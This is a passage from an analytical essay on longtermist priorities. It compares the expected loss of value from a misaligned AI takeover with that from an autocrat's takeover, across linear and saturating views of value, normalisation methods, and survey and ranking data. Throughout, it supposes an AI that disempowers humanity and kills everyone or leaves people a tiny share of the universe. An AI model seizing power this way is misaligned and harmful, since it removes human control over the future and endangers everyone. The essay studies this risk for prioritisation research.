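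For policies that reduce one risk and increase the other, the formula also gives the largest increase worth accepting. 80,000 Hours points out that a sole AI developer would have no competitors pushing it to skimp on safety, which might make an AI takeover less likely, but a single project also puts power in fewer hands. If merging all AI projects cut the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point, the merger would be worth doing on the linear view as long as it raised the chance of an autocrat's takeover by no more than 1.25 points at *c* = 0.5, or 6 points at *c* = 0.12. MacAskill thinks that plans for a single project look worse once people care about how good the future is as well as whether humanity survives.

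MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, in a supplement to the "Better Futures" essays, note that aliens might settle our part of the universe if nothing from Earth did. An AI that filled the galaxies with paperclips would then be worse than extinction, because it would keep out aliens who might have used the galaxies well. But a free human civilisation and an autocrat would keep the aliens out too. If all three took the same galaxies, we would subtract the same amount from *a*, *b* and *c*, and the differences between them would not change.

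### The same comparison when value levels off

The saturating judge who is half satisfied by one good galaxy gives a future without a takeover a score of almost exactly 1, even if people use only half of the resources well. A future under an autocrat who reliably leaves a tenth of the resources for good uses scores only about 4 parts in 10 billion lower, so this judge would lose practically nothing under such an autocrat.

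The AI's future scores almost 1 if the AI keeps people alive and leaves them a millionth of the universe, and 0 if it kills everyone, so its expected loss is roughly the chance that it kills everyone. Greenblatt's estimate of 25% gives a loss of 0.25. MacAskill, commenting on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), put the chance that humanity survives beyond 2100 after AIs disempower it at more than 50% and maybe 80% or more. At 80%, the loss would be about 0.2.

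With a loss of 0.25 for the AI, the relative loss is around 600 million. The number is this large only because the divisor is close to zero, and it should fall sharply as soon as the judge doubts the autocrat. In the next table, the autocrat might leave nobody living well, by keeping everything, killing people or giving them lives that aren't worth much.

| Chance that nobody lives well under the autocrat | Loss from the autocrat | Loss from the AI | Relative loss |
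|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000000004 | 0.25 | about 600 million |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A one-in-a-hundred doubt about the autocrat brings the ratio down from 600 million to 25. If half of all possible autocrats would keep everything for themselves, an autocrat's takeover is twice as bad as an AI's. (An autocrat who tortured people on a large scale could push the loss above 1.)

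The same doubt applies to the AI, because it might keep humans alive but in bad conditions. If a third of the futures in which humans survive were miserable enough to score 0, the AI's loss would rise from 0.25 to 0.50. The loss also depends on how much space the survivors get. If the AI gave them one star system, a judge who wants a galaxy would consider the future nearly worthless, and the loss would be almost 1. A judge who is half satisfied by a star system would score survival at 0.5, so the expected score would be 0.375 and the loss about 0.62.

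### How good is the future without a takeover?

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a figure that could serve as *c*. In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. He later moved closer to 10% because of the arguments about moral progress and trade that went into "Better Futures", and more analysis lowered the figure slightly to 5–10%. This is a guess by two people who have thought about the question for a long time, and it rose at least fivefold while they worked on it.

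The estimate is low because they think the best uses of resources are a narrow target. It is well above zero because people who aim at those uses might achieve much of what they want by trading with everyone else.

An average "given survival" can still include takeovers. In the supplement, MacAskill and Trammell count a civilisation as surviving unless something locks it into a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero. On a linear view, an AI that leaves a millionth therefore counts as a failure to survive, but an autocrat who leaves a tenth counts as survival and enters the average. They admit that this division can be unintuitive, but they couldn't find a better one. To get *c*, we have to remove the takeovers from the average. If the average is 8% and a fifth of the surviving futures are autocracies worth almost nothing, the other four-fifths must average 10%. Unless takeovers make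 up a large part of the surviving futures, this correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

Putting *c* = 0.05 or 0.1 into the formula next to *a* = 0.1 gives results that almost nobody believes. At *c* = 0.1 the autocrat's takeover loses no value, and at *c* = 0.05 it makes the future twice as good. The error comes from mixing two kinds of number. The autocrat's tenth is a share of resources, scored as if every galaxy in it went to the best possible use, whereas the 5–10% already allows for people using resources much less well than they could.

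To compare like with like, suppose that the autocrat leaves a tenth of the galaxies to other people, who use them about as well as people would have used all of them. Then *a* is a tenth of *c*, or 0.005 to 0.01, and the relative loss is 1.11 whatever *c* is. It would be 2 if the autocrat left half the galaxies and 10 if the autocrat left nine-tenths. So a low estimate of the future's value doesn't make an autocrat more tolerable by comparison.

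That assumption could be wrong in either direction. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that trade between people with different values is the most likely route to a mostly great future. If the autocrat decides how to use the tenth, there's nobody to trade with, so *a* could be far below a tenth of *c* and the relative loss would be close to 1. But readers of their drafts who expected a dictator to work out what is good and then do it should put *a* near *c*, or even above it. On their view, little is lost if an autocrat takes over, and almost all the effort should go into stopping the AI.

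A low *c* reduces the possible gain from preventing any takeover. MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% if we survive. Removing the whole 20% risk would add 0.02 to the expected value, and so would raising the value of the surviving futures from 10% to 12.5%. He thinks the two problems are roughly comparable as priorities, mainly because it is harder to see how to improve the future than how to protect it.

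The relevant *c* may be lower still, because the worlds that need saving are probably worse than average. MacAskill and Trammell give an example with two equally likely states of the world. In a well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2%, and the future is worth 19% if people survive. In a badly run world, the risk is 38%, and the future is worth 1% if people survive. The average value across the two worlds is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world, so the future they save is worth 1.9% on average.

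This matters for comparing rulers because the worlds where an autocrat nearly wins may not be the worlds where an AI nearly wins. Suppose that a country on the verge of autocracy has bad institutions and would use the future half as well even if the coup failed, so that *c* is 0.1 for the AI and 0.05 for the autocrat. If the AI would leave none of that value and the autocrat a tenth, the losses are 0.1 and 0.045, and the relative loss is 2.2 instead of 1.11. The relative loss could instead fall if AI takeovers mostly threaten societies too careless to notice that anything is wrong.

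### Averaging over views of value

So far each judge has been certain of one view. Most people who have read the arguments for and against a ceiling on value are uncertain, and should give some credence to both sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse work through an example with three utilitarian views, giving each a credence of one-third.

| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
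|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Bounded above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bounded above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The obvious way to combine the views is to multiply each score by its credence and add the results. The common-sense utopia then scores (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53. Someone using this method would be indifferent between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with about a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction. The average would still be about 0.53 if the score on the unbounded view were 10⁻²² instead of 0.0001, as it would be for a society around one star.

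That average depends on how we scale each view's scores relative to the others'. Multiplying all of a view's scores by ten leaves its preferences between gambles unchanged, so we can't tell from a single view how large its units are compared with another view's. Adding up the scores above is like adding prices in three currencies without checking the exchange rates. Setting extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on every view assumes that the difference between those two outcomes matters equally on all three views.

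MacAskill and Moorhouse find this method implausible because it ties a view's influence to the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, this meant the best feasible future was more than a billion times better than previously thought. Someone who kept its score at 1 would have had to shrink that view's scores for everything else, so the view would have kept less than a billionth of its influence over choices of a familiar size. It seems absurd that learning the universe is huge should make people ignore the one view on which its size matters.

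Variance normalisation instead fixes the units by picking a probability distribution over possible futures and rescaling each view's scores to have the same spread, so that no view has more at stake in general than any other. Suppose the distribution gives the best feasible future a 10% chance, a thousand good galaxies 50% and extinction 40%. The linear scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 and the saturating scores, with one galaxy as the halfway point, have 0.49, so we multiply the linear scores by about 1.6. If the best future had only a 1% chance and the thousand galaxies 59%, the linear scores would bunch near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and we would multiply them by about 4.9. The linear view therefore gets more weight in choices where a great future is possible if the distribution makes such futures rarer.

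Pairwise comparison matches the units of two views using something they agree about. In the example, the unbounded view and the view bounded only above both count harm without limit, and they agree about every choice that involves only harms. So it seems natural to make the worst future equally bad on both, which means multiplying the unbounded scores by 10,000. The two bounded views agree about every choice between good futures, so their scores for those futures can stay as they are. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on each of the others.

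Two policies that MacAskill and Moorhouse compare show how much this matters. The cautious one gives a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, with a 5% chance each of the best future and extinction. The ambitious one gives a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. If we fix extinction at 0 and the best future at 1, the cautious policy averages 0.53 and the ambitious one −333. After the pairwise adjustment, the cautious policy scores about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667. In their own calculation, variance normalisation puts the cautious policy slightly ahead.

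MacAskill and Moorhouse don't draw strong conclusions from this, but they think the more plausible methods give the unbounded view more at stake between extinction and the best future. The linear view would then dominate many comparisons, even for someone who gives each view the same credence. They also mention a way to resist this result. Supporters of the linear view have the most to gain if the universe turns out to offer far more value than we think, perhaps an infinite amount, so they might give up influence in a modest universe like ours in return for more influence in a vast one. If supporters of the different views had made that bargain before anyone knew how big the universe is, the linear view should get very little weight here.

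### The two rulers under both views

This comparison splits credence equally between the linear view and a saturating view that reaches half its maximum value at one galaxy. A future without a takeover scores 0.5 on the linear view and 1 on the saturating view. The AI has a 25% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise leaves people a millionth of the universe. Two autocrats leave the same amount on average. The steady autocrat always leaves a tenth of the universe, and people live well on it. The erratic one is equally likely to leave a fifth or nothing.

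| Loss from | Linear view | Saturating view |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Steady autocrat | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Erratic autocrat | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If we fix extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on both views, the average losses are 0.375 for the AI, 0.20 for the steady autocrat and 0.45 for the erratic one. The AI's loss is therefore about 1.9 times the steady autocrat's and 0.83 times the erratic autocrat's.

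For the pairwise method, suppose both views treat a galaxy of torment as equally bad, and the first bit of good on each view cancels an equal bit of torment. A galaxy of torment scores −1 on both views, the maximum value on the saturating view is 1, and the whole universe is worth 20 billion on the linear view. The saturating view contributes almost nothing to the average, so the relative loss is 1.25 for either autocrat. The AI is now worse than the erratic autocrat, which reverses the ranking.

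The AI's average loss overtakes the erratic autocrat's once the linear view has 2.5 times as much at stake as the saturating one, so a weight far below 20 billion is enough to make the AI worse. Under variance normalisation, the first distribution above gives the linear view a weight of 1.6, which leaves the autocrat slightly worse, and the second gives it 4.9, which makes the AI slightly worse. The ranking under this method therefore depends on how rare one already believes great futures to be.

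The reversal point also moves with *c*. If a future without a takeover is worth 0.1 on the linear view, and an erratic autocrat leaves a tenth of that on average, the linear loss is 0.10 from the AI and 0.09 from the autocrat. There would then have to be 25 times as much at stake on the linear view for the AI to be the greater loss overall. With the steady autocrat, the ranking never reverses, because the AI is worse on both views.

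### What people choose to work on

Priorities depend on the size of each loss, how likely each takeover is, and how much one more person could do about it. In May 2026 Hutchinson asked why people who care about the long-term future had shifted their focus from human extinction towards dangers such as extreme power concentration. The reasons that came up in conversation were mostly about likelihood. Alignment looked more promising than some had expected, AI was improving slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it, and American government was in a worse state than expected. Hutchinson found these reasons solid but suspected that some of the shift was social, since opposing concentrated power appeals to many people who don't think about the distant future.

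MacAskill replied on 20 May with the results of a survey he had run at the Existential Security Summit that February. It asked people to rank nine areas by where they would place one highly capable person who could work productively on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. The effect of AI on how people reason and coordinate tied for third with governance after the arrival of human-level AI, and biological risks came fifth. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they probably weren't typical even of the summit.

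We also can't infer from the ranking that these 16 people would rather live under the AI. A question about where to put one more person favours neglected problems, and MacAskill estimated in the same reply that AI safety gets ten to a hundred times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, as work on AI-enabled power concentration. If the two takeovers are equally likely and each doubling of effort cuts either risk by the same proportion, one more person achieves ten to a hundred times as much on power concentration. That would outweigh a relative loss of 1.25 or 6, so a linear judge who thinks the AI is the worse ruler could still put power concentration first. It wouldn't outweigh the relative loss of 600 million for a saturating judge who fully trusts the autocrat, but almost any doubt about the autocrat would shrink that loss enough for it to do so.

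80,000 Hours has kept the opposite order, though narrowly. In June 2025, its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* announced a profile on AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list, and suggested that working on them might matter even more than working on AI takeover because they were so neglected. By January 2026 the list, as reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026), put power-seeking AI first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how solvable they seem. Its *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, compared with tens on many other risks, and its profile on power concentration counts a few dozen working on that problem.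 These numbers fit MacAskill's estimate fairly well.

Outside this community, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts how likely various harms would be after practical mitigation. They put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 10% for the centralisation of power, and also for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. These estimates don't measure how much of the universe a ruler would leave to anyone.

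Shares of resources also play little part in the 80,000 Hours ranking. The profile on extreme power concentration puts a fair amount of weight on the intuition that handing the future to a few people is wrong. It also argues that unchecked rulers commit atrocities, that political powerlessness is unjust in itself, and that a small group would bring fewer values and perhaps less moral reflection to the decisions that matter. It describes these arguments as more brittle than the intuition. The profile discusses space mainly as a way to gain power, since whoever leads in AI might be the first to claim resources beyond the Earth.

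Someone could accept all of those reasons and hold either view of value. Injustice is just as unjust if value levels off at one galaxy, and an atrocity on Earth makes a negligible difference to a linear total over 20 billion galaxies. The argument about lost diversity and reflection bears most directly on the calculation, because it gives a reason to think that *a* is well below *c*, but 80,000 Hours doesn't estimate either number.
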